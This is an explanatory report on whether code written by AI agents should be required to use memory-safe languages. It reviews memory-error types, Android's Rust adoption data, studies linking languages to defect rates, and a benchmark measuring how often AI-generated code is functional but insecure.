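# Should AI-written software be required to use memory-safe languages?

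## What is memory safety, and why is it disputed for AI-written code?

Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only memory that belongs to it, and only while that memory belongs to it. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems, web browsers and network equipment, the programmer has to ensure this, so engineers call these languages memory-unsafe. In memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java, Go and Python, the compiler (the tool that turns source text into a runnable program) or the system that runs the program ensures it, so ordinary code cannot access memory it shouldn't.

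The difference matters for security because an attacker who can make a program write to the wrong place in memory can often run their own code inside it. In *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) trace such failures back at least to the Morris worm of 1988 and note that one faulty line among several million can give an attacker control of the whole system.

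AI agents, which use a large language model to plan and carry out programming tasks with little supervision, write a growing share of new code. Some engineers and security specialists think agents should have to use memory-safe languages, or a safe subset of an unsafe language, which is what remains when a tool forbids the dangerous features. A legislature could impose this requirement, or a company could include it in the instructions it gives its own agents. Official bodies have so far recommended safe languages but not required them. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities*, which calls safe languages the "most comprehensive mitigation" and encourages organisations to adopt them.

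### How a program uses memory

To a running program, memory is a long row of numbered bytes. A byte's number is its address, and a pointer is a value that holds an address. A program keeps its data in two main regions, the stack and the heap. The stack holds each function's local variables in a block that appears when the function starts and disappears when it returns, both automatically. The heap holds data whose size or lifetime isn't known in advance, such as a document that a user is still typing. The program requests a heap block of a given size (allocation) and receives a pointer to it. When the program no longer needs the block, it gives it back (freeing), and the next request may receive the same bytes.

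An ordinary C pointer is only an address. It carries no record of how long the block is, or of whether the program has already freed it. Two short examples show what follows from that. The first is a write past the end of a buffer, a block of memory that holds data in transit:

```c
char name[8];
name[i] = 'x';
```

The array `name` has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose `i` comes from a file or a network message and is 8. The compiled C program adds `i` to the array's address and stores the byte there without checking that `i` is in range. The byte overwrites memory next to the array, which may hold another variable or the address the function should return to. Usually nothing visible happens at first. The program continues with a damaged value, and the fault shows up later in an unrelated place, or never.

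For the same assignment, Java, Go, Python and Rust first compare `i` with the length of the array. Since 8 is out of range, nothing is written. Java and Python raise an exception, an error the program can catch and handle, while Go and Rust panic, which is a controlled stop. A programmer who expects bad input can also avoid the panic. In an example from *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026), Rust's `get` method returns `None` when asked for the byte at index 3 of a three-byte packet, and the calling code has to decide what a missing byte means.

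The second example uses memory after the program has freed it:

```c
int *balance = malloc(sizeof(int));
*balance = 100;
free(balance);
printf("%d\n", *balance);
```

The last line reads through a pointer to a block that the program no longer owns. A crash would at least expose the error, but often the program doesn't crash. *CUP* (2017), a paper on a tool that detects such errors in C and C++, explains that the allocator may already have given the same memory to a new object, so the address is still valid but holds something else. The line may print 100, or it may print part of another customer's record. A write in its place would silently alter that record. The mistake is obvious here, but in a large program the `free` and the later use may be in different files, and the error may occur only when two events arrive in an unusual order.

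Java, Go and Python have no `free` for the programmer to call. The running system keeps the block for as long as any part of the program can still reach it, so the last line would find 100. Rust does free the block promptly, and stops the mistake earlier:

```rust
let balance = Box::new(100);
drop(balance);
println!("{balance}");
```

`Box::new` allocates memory on the heap and `drop` frees it. The compiler rejects the third line with the message "borrow of moved value" and produces no program.

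### The kinds of memory error and undefined behaviour

The write past the array is a spatial error, which is an access outside the bounds of the object the pointer was made for, even if the address falls inside another live object. The use after freeing is a temporal error, which is an access to an object that no longer exists. Freeing the same block twice and keeping a pointer to a stack variable after its function has returned are also temporal errors. An uninitialised read happens when a program reads memory before storing anything in it, and so gets whatever data was left there, which may be a password. Java and Go prevent this by filling new memory with zeros, and Rust's compiler prevents it by rejecting code that reads a variable that may have no value yet.

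A data race can occur only in a program with several threads, which are strands of execution that share memory. It occurs when one thread writes to a location while another reads or writes the same location, unless all the accesses are atomic, meaning indivisible operations that the hardware coordinates. In a data race, one thread may see a value that the other has only half written.

With minor exceptions, C and C++ class all of these as undefined behaviour, which means the language definition gives them no meaning. This can do more than produce a wrong value, because compilers optimise on the assumption that undefined behaviour never occurs. If a function reads through a pointer and then tests whether the pointer is null (points to nothing), the compiler may delete the test, because a null pointer would already have made the earlier read undefined. A safety check that a reviewer can see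 in the source may therefore be missing from the finished program. According to *Behavior considered undefined*, a page of the Rust reference manual, if Rust code calls a C function that has undefined behaviour, the entire program is undefined, including the Rust parts.

A panic differs from undefined behaviour because the language defines what happens. Ralf Jung (2025), in *There is no memory safety without thread safety*, argues that people who ask for memory safety really want the absence of undefined behaviour, whatever the cause of the breach. On his view, the finer categories of breach help with diagnosis but don't show which breaches are more dangerous.

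### Three ways to prevent memory errors

Most safe languages combine garbage collection with bounds checks. A garbage collector is a part of the running system that periodically finds the blocks of memory the program can no longer reach and frees them. Bounds checks handle spatial errors, the collector handles temporal ones, and a few prohibitions cover the remaining cases. *Off to the Races* (Cox, 2010) lists them for Go: a program can't reinterpret the bits of one type as another, create a pointer from an arbitrary address, or release memory by hand. This approach uses processor time and extra memory, and gives the programmer less control over when work happens. Most applications tolerate that easily, but an operating-system kernel or an engine controller may not. A less visible drawback, which Watson and colleagues point out, is that the systems that run Java, JavaScript and Python depend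 heavily on C and C++. An error in that underlying code can undo the safety guarantee for the programs that run on it. This is a particular worry for web browsers, which run JavaScript from any site the user visits.

Rust has no garbage collector. Each value has exactly one owner, and the compiler inserts code to free the value when its owner goes out of scope. Assigning the value to another variable or passing it to a function transfers ownership and makes the old name unusable, which is why the `drop` example fails to compile. Code can also borrow a value by taking a reference to it. At any moment, a value can have either many read-only references or a single one that can write, and no reference may outlive the value.

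The borrow checker is the part of the compiler that enforces these rules. Suppose a program holds a reference to the first item of a list and then appends an item. Appending may move the list to a larger block of memory, leaving the reference pointing at the old, freed block. A C++ compiler accepts this code, but the borrow checker rejects it because appending needs write access to the list while the reference is still in use.

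The rules also apply to threads. In *Local Reasoning for Global Properties*, Laurence Tratt (2026) gives the example of a list that one thread hands to another. The first thread can no longer use the list, and if both threads need to write to it, the program compiles only if the programmer wraps the list in a type such as a lock. The compiler therefore rejects data races. Rust still checks array bounds while the program runs, because array positions often depend on input.

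Watson and colleagues rate Rust's run-time overhead as negligible or small. Programmers instead spend effort learning Rust's rules and restructuring code that would run safely but that the compiler rejects. Some components also need unsafe code, which the programmer marks as exempt from some checks.

The remaining method keeps the language unchanged and checks every pointer as the program runs. The compiler attaches to each pointer a hidden record of the object it may reach, and each access is checked against that record. Researchers built such schemes for C years ago, including SoftBound for spatial errors and CETS for temporal ones. Fil-C, a recent compiler for C and C++, combines hidden records with a garbage collector. *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) notes that some programs run a few times slower, need a garbage collector, and cannot link with components from an ordinary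 C compiler. Errors that would have silently corrupted memory instead crash the program, which is safer but can still cause an outage.

| Language | Who frees heap memory | Array index out of range | Data race |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C++ | mainly the programmer | no check by default | undefined behaviour |
| Java, C#, JavaScript, Python, Ruby | the running system | exception or empty value | possibly stale values, memory intact |
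| Go | garbage collector | panic | can corrupt memory |
| Swift | automatic counting of references | program stops | compile-time error under strict checking |
| Rust | the compiler, by ownership | panic or empty value | compile-time error |

Go's status as a memory-safe language is debatable. The guide that CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published in June 2025 includes it among the safe languages, alongside Rust, Java, C#, Swift, Python and Ruby, according to SoS-VO's *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities*. Jung objects that Go is, strictly speaking, not memory-safe, and demonstrates this with a short program. Go represents certain values as a pair of pointers, one to the data and one to the functions that operate on it. If one thread replaces such a value while another reads it, the reader can get one old pointer and one new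 one. In Jung's example, the program then treats the number 42 as an address and crashes. He grants that Go is much closer to the safe languages than to C, and that its tools find this particular race quickly. The usual classification holds for most purposes, but a rule that said only "memory-safe" would leave it unclear whether Go qualifies.

Zig, a newer systems language, is not memory-safe. It can check array bounds, but programmers free memory by hand, and the language does not reliably stop a program from using that memory afterward.

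### What the guarantee leaves out

A memory-safe program can still be wrong, insecure or broken. A bank's transfer function can subtract the fee twice while making only valid memory accesses. If a web service returns any requested invoice without checking that it belongs to the logged-in user, the compiler cannot detect the missing authorisation check. In an injection flaw, a program inserts a user's text into a command for another system, such as a database, and the text contains a command of its own. Watson and colleagues treat injection as a separate domain, to be addressed with programming interfaces that keep data and commands apart.

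Safe languages also permit memory leaks, where a program keeps memory it no longer needs until the machine runs short. They permit deadlocks, where two threads wait for each other forever, and race conditions in the wider sense, where the outcome depends on which of two events comes first. *What unsafe does*, a chapter of Rust's official handbook on unsafe code, lists these among the things the language regards as safe, along with crashes and deleting the production database. A panic prevents corruption, but an attacker who can trigger one at will can keep a service offline.

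The guarantee also depends on the library code a program calls. In November 2026, Bae reported in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had found several flaws in the library that ships with Rust, some of which let a program with no unsafe code of its own trigger undefined behaviour.

### The dispute

Supporters of a requirement point first to the volume of AI-written code. Cable, who advised CISA before founding a company that secures AI coding, describes his team launching several agents at once and leaving them to work in the background. In mid-2026 he predicted that within six to twelve months AI rather than people would review most shipped code. If nobody reads the code, a compiler check on every line matters more, and it still applies however good attackers' models become. Attacks are also getting cheaper. NYU's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable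 Defenses Pay Off*, by Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson, argues that the lasting answer is software that relies on memory-safe languages, sandboxing and formal verification from the start. The old objection was a lack of resources. DFRLab's *The Great Despiser* (2024) recounts how the BSA, a software trade association, stressed that security work never has enough money, people or hours. Agents have weakened that objection considerably, at least where the obstacle was learning a strict language. In *Fast and Hard Code* (2026), Armin Ronacher, a long-time Rust programmer, writes that familiarity with a language no longer matters, and that he sees people shipping Rust who would not have chosen it before. He also sees new projects in Zig, which does not guarantee memory safety. This suggests that convenience alone will not steer agents towards safe languages, and it gives supporters a reason to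 want a rule.

Opponents mostly accept that the guarantee works but question how much a rule would achieve. Cable himself says that his customers' flaws increasingly depend on context, such as an authorisation check that looks reasonable but breaks the company's own rules, and that no choice of language would catch those. Keller, in *Why Rust solves a Problem we no longer have*, would put the effort into machine-checkable specifications and proofs, with the code as a by-product. A flat rule would also most affect kernels, drivers and other low-level software, where some unsafe operations are unavoidable, and it would either block that work or need many exemptions. Owners of C programs have other remedies, such as Fil-C, and even Sarnacki, who defends Rust, hopes that projects able to accept Fil-C's drawbacks will use it. Herb Sutter, a leading figure in the standardisation of C++, disputes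 that the language is "too unsafe to use". Replacing working code can also mean losing bug fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used C program curl, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that his project had made some 200 bug fixes in little more than three weeks, and that none of the Rust rewrites of curl had them.

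## What does the record of human-written software show about language and defects?

Supporters of a requirement usually start from the statistic that about 70% of serious security flaws are memory errors. That figure holds for the large C and C++ programs it describes. Studies that count all types of bugs across all kinds of projects find that language matters much less.

### The 70% figure

Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, told the BlueHat security conference in 2019 that memory-safety problems accounted for about 70% of the company's security patches over the previous 12 years, as CIO Dive reported. That July, Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) specified that about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which Microsoft assigns a CVE each year are memory-safety issues. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered entry in the public register of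 known security flaws. According to Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019), the proportion had hardly changed in more than a decade, and the company concluded that its tools and guidance were not preventing these errors.

The Chromium project, which develops the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, found the same proportion. Its *Memory safety* covers 912 security bugs in the released version of the browser that the team had rated high or critical since 2015. Around 70% were memory errors, and half of those were uses of memory after it had been freed. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) dates the result to 2020.

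Both figures are shares of reported security flaws, so they leave out ordinary bugs and flaws that nobody has found. They also differ slightly in scope, since Microsoft included every flaw with a CVE and Chromium only the serious ones. Most importantly, both come from products written largely in C and C++. The 70% figure is therefore an estimate of how much a safe language could prevent in operating systems, browsers and similar software. A firm that writes web services in Java or Python has almost no memory errors in its own code, so a rule requiring memory-safe languages could not remove 70% of its vulnerabilities.

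### Android's move to safe languages

Android, Google's phone operating system, is the best-documented case of a large C and C++ product shifting its new code towards memory-safe languages. Its apps and upper layers already used memory-safe Java and Kotlin, but its lower layers needed a language with direct control over the hardware. The team began to prioritise safe languages for new code around 2019 and announced support for Rust in the operating system itself in 2021. Google's *Memory safe languages in Android 13* (2022) describes Android 13 as the first version in which most new code was in a safe language. Rust made up about 21% of that version's new native code (C, C++ and Rust). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that by 2025 Google's own developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++, after subtracting deleted lines.

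Over the same years, memory errors fell from three quarters of Android's vulnerabilities to under a fifth. The counts and percentages below come from Google's reports of 2022, 2024 and 2025. The approximate figures in the last column are calculated from them by division.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
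| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | not given | below 20% | not given |

The counts are better evidence than the percentages, because other vulnerabilities roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, which lowered the memory-safety share more than the fall in memory errors alone would have. If other vulnerabilities had stayed at 70, the 2022 share would have been about 55%. Still, the number of memory-safety flaws fell by more than 80% in five years, despite a slight rise in 2023, when Google received unusually many reports.

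The remaining flaws also did less damage. Google reported that in 2022 memory errors made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of those that an attacker could exploit remotely. They also accounted for 78% of the flaws that attackers were known to have used against Android devices over the preceding few years. A permissions bug typically exposes one kind of data to an app already on the phone, whereas a memory error can give an attacker everything the attacked process can access. Attackers can also chain several memory errors to break out of a sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them.

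Google did not run an experiment, and it acknowledges in its 2022 post that correlation need not mean causation. In the same period, the company hardened the memory allocator, put error-detection tools on production phones and expanded fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it large numbers of machine-generated inputs. Google argues that these measures can't explain the change, because other projects adopted the same tools and saw no comparable shift in the kinds of flaw. The argument is reasonable but loose, since those projects differ from Android in many other ways. Phones also still contain a lot of older and third-party C and C++ code. TechRadar's *Google patches 129 Android security flaws* (March 2026) reported that attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws, a memory error in a Qualcomm graphics component.

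### Why old code improved without a rewrite

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Google had decided early on to leave it there. In *Rust in the Android platform* (2021), Google wrote that rewriting tens of millions of lines was not feasible, and that old code was not the most urgent problem because about half of Android's memory bugs were less than a year old.

When a team stops adding to a component, few new flaws enter it, and the number of old ones shrinks as people find and fix them. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) models this as exponential decay, in which people remove roughly the same fraction of the remaining flaws each year. If flaws last L years on average, the fraction still present after t years is e^(−t/L).

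For Android and Chromium, Google's figures correspond to an average flaw lifetime of about 2.5 years. After five years, e^(−5/2.5), or about 14%, of the original flaws remain, so new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, which outside researchers measured in other projects, about 30% remain and the ratio is 3.4. Google also simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to switch new development to memory-safe languages. By the final year of the simulation, memory-safety flaws had dropped sharply, although the amount of unsafe code had grown.

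The 4.1-year figure comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* by Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), who studied 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source C and C++ projects. They identified the change that fixed each flaw and used the project's history to estimate when the flaw was introduced. They checked this method against 1,171 flaws whose origin was already on record. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, and half the flaws were gone after about 1,041 days. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium to almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. An exponential curve fitted the data well up to about 5,000 days, which covered 98% of the flaws.

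An independent study of Android, *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019), traced 549 patched vulnerabilities back to the changes that might have introduced them. Since several changes could be responsible for one flaw, it gives the average lifetime as a range, from 883 to 1,350 days (2.4 to 3.7 years). Google's figure of 2.5 years is near the low end of that range.

Alexopoulos and colleagues were less optimistic about C and C++ projects as a whole. The average age of the flaws that developers fixed rose by about 43 days a year. The researchers thought it more likely that the projects were introducing flaws at least as fast as they fixed them than that they were running out of new flaws and working through old ones, which should have changed the shape of the age distribution but did not. This fits Google's case for changing how people write new code, but it offers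 little reassurance to a project that keeps writing new C. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, report a similar pattern over 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with age, yet today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

These lifetimes cover only flaws that somebody found, so the data omit old flaws that no one looks for. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubted that people search the oldest code much less than other old code, but they also described four Linux flaws that had survived for around 13 years. A fuzzer eventually exposed two of them, both in USB drivers. Old C code becomes safer only while people keep searching it and fixing what they find. If AI makes searching easier, people will find hidden flaws sooner, and maintainers will have to fix them before attackers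 use them.

### How many flaws per line?

Vulnerability density, the number of known vulnerabilities per million lines of code, makes it possible to compare languages regardless of how much code is written in each. Android contains roughly 5 million lines of Rust, about 4% of it in unsafe blocks. Vander Stoep counts one memory-safety vulnerability in all the Rust code, an overflow that Google fixed before release, which gives a density of 0.2. He puts the historical density of Android's C and C++ at close to 1,000 and describes the reduction as more than a thousandfold.

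One flaw is too few to estimate a rate precisely, because Google might have found three or four with slightly worse luck. The usual way to account for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number were about 5.6, there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding one flaw or none, so 5.6 is the upper end of the 95% interval. Over 5 million lines, that is 1.1 flaws per million, still about 900 times lower than 1,000 per million.

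The figure for C and C++ is less certain than the one for Rust. Its likely source is Google's 2022 post, which put the density above one flaw per thousand lines in "many" C and C++ components, naming media, Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range radio behind contactless payment). These components process data from outside the phone, so researchers and attackers study them closely. The average across the platform is probably much lower. At one flaw per thousand lines, even 10 million lines would hold 10,000 flaws, and at the 2019 rate of 223 a year Google would need about 45 years to report them all. The public bulletins list only the more serious flaws, which probably explains only part of the gap. If the real average were 50 per million lines, a twentieth of Google's figure, Rust's upper limit would still be about 45 times lower.

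The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. The decay model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Assuming the average line of Android's Rust is two years old, people have found about 55% of the flaws so far if the average flaw lasts 2.5 years, and about 39% if it lasts 4.1 years. Correcting for the slower case multiplies the Rust density by 2.6. Even with this correction, the Poisson upper limit and the reduced figure for C and C++, Rust has roughly one seventeenth of the density of C and C++. The real gap is probably much wider, but the data can't establish a factor of a thousand.

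Some weaknesses in this evidence cannot be corrected numerically. Google did not choose at random which components to write in Rust. The Rust components include the phone's key storage, ultra-wideband radio software and virtualisation system, which are low-level and security-sensitive, and which Google says it would otherwise have written in C++. Rust therefore probably wasn't used only for the easy components. However, most of them are new designs, and a new C++ component might also have turned out better than a twenty-year-old one. Google also measured its own project, and it supports Rust financially, with a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation in 2024. Vulnerability counts also depend heavily on how hard people look, which is partly why Alexopoulos and colleagues chose to study how long vulnerabilities last.

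### Rollbacks, revisions and review time

Google also compared routine code changes in Rust and C++. The most informative measure is the rollback rate, the share of changes that developers had to reverse urgently because of an unexpected bug. Any serious bug can cause a rollback, not just a memory error. In 2024 Google reported that the rate for Rust was less than half that for C++. A year later Vander Stoep reported that it was about a quarter of the C++ rate for medium and large changes. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review.

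A raw comparison could mislead, since large changes fail more often than small ones and the people who pick up a new language may be unusually able. To control for size, Google sorted changes into four classes, from extra small to large, and compared Rust with C++ within each class. This slightly favours C++, because Rust code provides slightly more functionality in the same number of lines. To limit differences between people, Google included only changes by its own Android platform developers, many of whom work in both languages. It also followed the measures from 2023 to 2025 to see whether Rust's advantage would fade as more people adopted it, and Rust's rollback rate kept falling. Vander Stoep suspects that growing experience with Rust explains a marked improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024.

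These controls are useful, but they do not make the tasks equal. Much C++ work changes old, entangled components that are easy to break by accident, while Rust work falls mostly in newer ones. Overlapping groups of developers also provide weaker evidence than the same developers doing the same job in both languages. The comparison makes it unlikely that Rust slowed Google's team down, but it is harder to say how much of the fourfold difference in rollbacks comes from the language itself.

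### Counting bugs of every kind

Researchers outside the large companies have mostly asked whether some languages produce more bugs of any kind. The best-known study, published in 2014 by Baishakhi Ray and colleagues, covered 729 projects in 17 languages on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They labelled a commit (a recorded change) as a bug fix if its message contained words such as "error", "bug" or "fix". They then used a regression to compare the number of bug fixes across languages, controlling for each project's age, size, number of developers and total commits. Eleven languages differed from the average. C, C++, Objective-C, JavaScript, PHP and Python had more bug fixes, while TypeScript, Clojure, Haskell, Ruby and Scala had fewer. Ray and colleagues called the effect small, and language accounted for less than 1% of the variation they measured.

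Many readers nevertheless took the study as proof that some languages cause fewer bugs. Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues reanalysed its data in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019) and found several problems. Many of the files counted as TypeScript were human-language translations with the same file extension, and some were older than TypeScript. Most commits from V8, a JavaScript engine written mainly in C++, counted as JavaScript because the sample had picked up its test files. The data omitted C and C++ header files, which often contain working code. Ten professional developers checked the labels on 400 commits and judged that 36% of those labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes. One was a change from tabs to spaces that its author had described as "formatting fixes".

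Berger and colleagues also corrected the statistics. Testing 16 languages at the usual 5% threshold gives a 56% chance of at least one false alarm, so they required stronger evidence for each. They also repeated the analysis 100,000 times on resampled data to allow for the wrong labels. Four of the eleven associations remained statistically significant. C++ had about 17% more bug-fixing commits than the average language, Clojure about 14% fewer, Haskell about 11% fewer and Ruby about 8% fewer. Even for C++ and Clojure, the two extremes, the model's predicted ranges of bug fixes for a future project overlapped so much that the difference would hardly matter in practice.

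Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that the reanalysis had largely reproduced the weak association they had found, and that the Bonferroni correction, the strictest of the statistical adjustments, was too conservative. They agreed that the effects were small and might not exist at all. Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019), in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²*, answered that a milder correction changed the result for only one language. They added that the four languages with results that remained statistically significant had no evident property in common. Haskell checks types before a program runs, Clojure does not, and Ruby belongs to a different programming tradition from both. Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2021), in *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data*, analysed the same data with different statistical methods and concluded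 that there is no simple answer, at least from this dataset, to which languages are more fault-prone.

The reanalysis gives little support to either side on memory safety. Clojure, Haskell and Ruby are memory-safe, but so are Java and Python, which, like C, did not differ reliably from the average. The sample contained no Rust.

### Why the answers differ

The general studies count every bug equally, and memory errors are a small part of the total. In Ray and colleagues' classification, 5.44% of bug fixes concerned memory and about 89% concerned general programming mistakes. If a project had 10,000 bugs in those proportions, including 100 serious vulnerabilities of which 70 were memory errors, removing every memory error would cut the bug count by about 5% and the serious vulnerabilities by 70%. The 5% drop would be hard to detect in a regression on total bug fixes, even though the software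 would be much more secure.

The 5.44% is uncertain. Berger and colleagues could not reconstruct the categories from the data and found less than half as many memory bugs as the original study had reported. Java also had an unusually high number of reported memory errors, which suggests that the category included problems that safe languages permit, such as memory leaks. But Berger and colleagues agree that most bugs don't depend on language. Setting the wrong network port, for example, is the same mistake in Rust as in C. In two projects that they examined more closely, only about 5% of the bugs were related to the language.

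Android's rollback figures suggest a wider benefit than removing memory errors alone could explain. Google attributes some of it to other features of Rust. For example, the compiler makes programmers handle operations that can fail, and it does not silently convert one type of number into another. Careful conventions can provide some of these protections in C++, and a language can be memory-safe without any of them. If Google is right, the wider benefit comes from Rust in particular, and a rule that also accepted Python or Go would not necessarily secure it. So far the evidence for this benefit comes from Google's own developers working on one product.

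## How often is AI-written code insecure, and how much depends on the language?

In the largest recent test, the newest AI models wrote code that worked but was vulnerable to a basic attack in roughly 13 to 28% of attempts at security-sensitive tasks. Other tests give much higher or lower figures, depending on the tasks. The language also matters, but mostly for reasons unrelated to memory safety. C does worst even on weaknesses that are not memory errors, and Go, which is on most lists of memory-safe languages, ranks alongside C++. Memory errors become more prominent when agents work in existing C and C++ projects.

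### Two tests for every program

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (October 2026), Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues gave 32 models the 119 tasks of CWEval, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) by Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025). The tasks are in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, and cover 31 types of weakness from the CWE catalogue. For each task, the model receives the beginning of a source file, with a comment describing what a function should do, and writes the function. The prompt doesn't mention security, because many users don't either. Each model attempted each task 100 times, which produced 380,800 programs.

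CWEval runs every program against two kinds of test. Take a function that writes an incoming message to a log. Python programs from several model families built the log entry in the following way:

```python
log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

A functional test might send `hello` and check that the log contains one new line with the time and the text. This program passes. An attack test might send a message containing a line break followed by `[09:15] Received: payment approved`. The log then has two new lines, one forged by the attacker, so the program fails. This weakness is called log injection, and removing line breaks from `msg` before writing it to the log would fix it.

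For every task, Peng and colleagues wrote one solution that passes both the functional and security tests and another that passes only the functional test. The two solutions show that the task can be solved securely and that functional testing alone would miss the insecure version. For the C tasks about memory, they compile the program with AddressSanitizer, which reports invalid memory accesses as the program runs.

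Running code to test for weaknesses is more reliable than scanning its text for suspicious patterns. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which a widely used scanner found the weakness in 18% of samples, while people reading the same samples found it in 74%. But attack tests cover only the attacks their designers thought of, so all of these rates are minimums.

Two measures summarise the results. The functionality-security gap is the percentage of all programs that work but are insecure, and the conditional vulnerability rate is the percentage of working programs that are insecure. If a model writes 100 programs for a task, 90 of them work, and 60 of those also withstand the attack, the gap is 90% − 60% = 30 percentage points and the conditional rate is (90 − 60) / 90 = 33%. If only 45 of another model's 100 programs work, and 15 of those are secure, its gap is also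 30 points, but its conditional rate is 67%. The conditional rate is better for comparing languages, because models write working code more often in some languages than in others.

The gap also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Santos de Moura and colleagues calculated it for one attempt and for 50, counting a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. With many attempts, a model whose programs are nearly always insecure can still score well. If only two of its 100 programs are secure, a random selection of 50 has about a 75% chance of including at least one of them (1 − (50 × 49) / (100 × 99)). Developers typically accept the first program they get, so the one-attempt figures are closer to ordinary use.

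### Newer models are safer, but not safe

The 32 models belong to seven families, two proprietary (Google and OpenAI) and five whose weights anyone can download (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). Santos de Moura and colleagues followed three successive versions of each family. When the newest flagship models had a single attempt, the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's code worked 94% of the time, so about 30% of its working programs were insecure.

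In every family, the newest flagship wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first one did. The gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure shrank only where the secure share rose faster. OpenAI's one-attempt gap fell from 30 points to 13. Google's barely changed, because its share of working programs rose from 69% to 94% and its share that were also secure rose by about as much.

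Cheaper models are sometimes riskier than flagship models from the same family. The difference between compact models and their flagships was statistically significant in nine of 22 comparisons, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight of those nine. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than the Pro model.

These rates are for prompts that don't mention security. When Peng and colleagues added a sentence asking for secure code, Claude 3.5 Haiku's chance of producing at least one working and secure program in ten attempts rose from 56% to 66%. Other models gained less, and a few scores fell.

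### Why C does worst

C had the highest conditional vulnerability rate of the five languages in 27 of the 32 models. Go and C++ came next, followed by JavaScript and Python. Memory errors don't seem to explain C's high rate. Santos de Moura and colleagues kept the C tasks about memory separate, and those tasks had the lowest rate of all in every model. C also came first when they compared only the 15 weaknesses that the benchmark tests in all five languages.

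The researchers read samples of the generated code to find out why. They concluded that models take the shortest route that the language, its libraries or the prompt offers, whether or not it is secure. One example is cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays one user's text without neutralising any code hidden in it, and another visitor's browser runs that code. The usual defence is escaping, which replaces characters such as `<` with harmless equivalents. Python and Go have library functions that do this in one call. In C, the model would have to write its own escaping function, but it usually joins the user's text to the page unescaped with `strcat`, the standard function for joining strings.

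| Weakness | Share of working programs that were insecure | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting, Gemini 3.7 Flash only | C 100%; Go and Python near zero | C lacks a ready-made escaping call |
| Accepting a login token without fixing the signature method | Go 73%, C 71%, Python 4% | the Python library refuses to read a token unless the programmer names the method |
| Loading data in a way that can run code hidden in it | Python 80%, JavaScript 0% | the prompt imports an unsafe loader in Python; the JavaScript loader is safe by default |

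In this benchmark, code in memory-safe languages is not consistently more secure. Go does about as badly as C with login tokens, and Python does far worse than JavaScript when loading data. Moving from C to Python would have prevented many of the flaws, but a good C library with an escaping function might have prevented the same ones. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore advise developers to put secure functions in the model's prompt, and library authors to make the secure call the default.

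Earlier studies found many more memory errors in AI-written C. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that Tihanyi and colleagues used formal verification, a mathematical analysis of a program's possible executions, to check 331,000 C programs from nine early models. At least 62% contained a vulnerability, and the models differed little. Kharma and colleagues found that the most frequent weaknesses in generated code were memory-management problems in C and C++, and mistakes in cryptography and in handling XML, a text format for data, in Java and Python.

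The 62% figure is compatible with the low rate on CWEval's memory tasks. A verifier can report any faulty execution, including ones an attacker could hardly use, while CWEval tries specific attack inputs. The models in the 2026 study are also much newer. CWEval has only 11 C tasks about memory, all single functions. In code that short, the model can usually see both the buffer and its length. Single-function tasks also can't reproduce errors that span several files, as many uses of freed memory do.

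### Weaknesses that persist or return

Log injection and HTTP response splitting, a similar weakness in web servers, both remained close to the maximum rate in every family, language and stage. A server's reply begins with headers, one per line, so an attacker who can insert line breaks into a header's value can add headers or replace the content of the page. The models often checked the header's type carefully and then copied in the value unchanged. Only OpenAI's GPT-5 clearly improved, handling more than half of its working programs securely, and later OpenAI models lost part of that gain. Both flaws involve only valid memory accesses, so none of the five languages prevents them.

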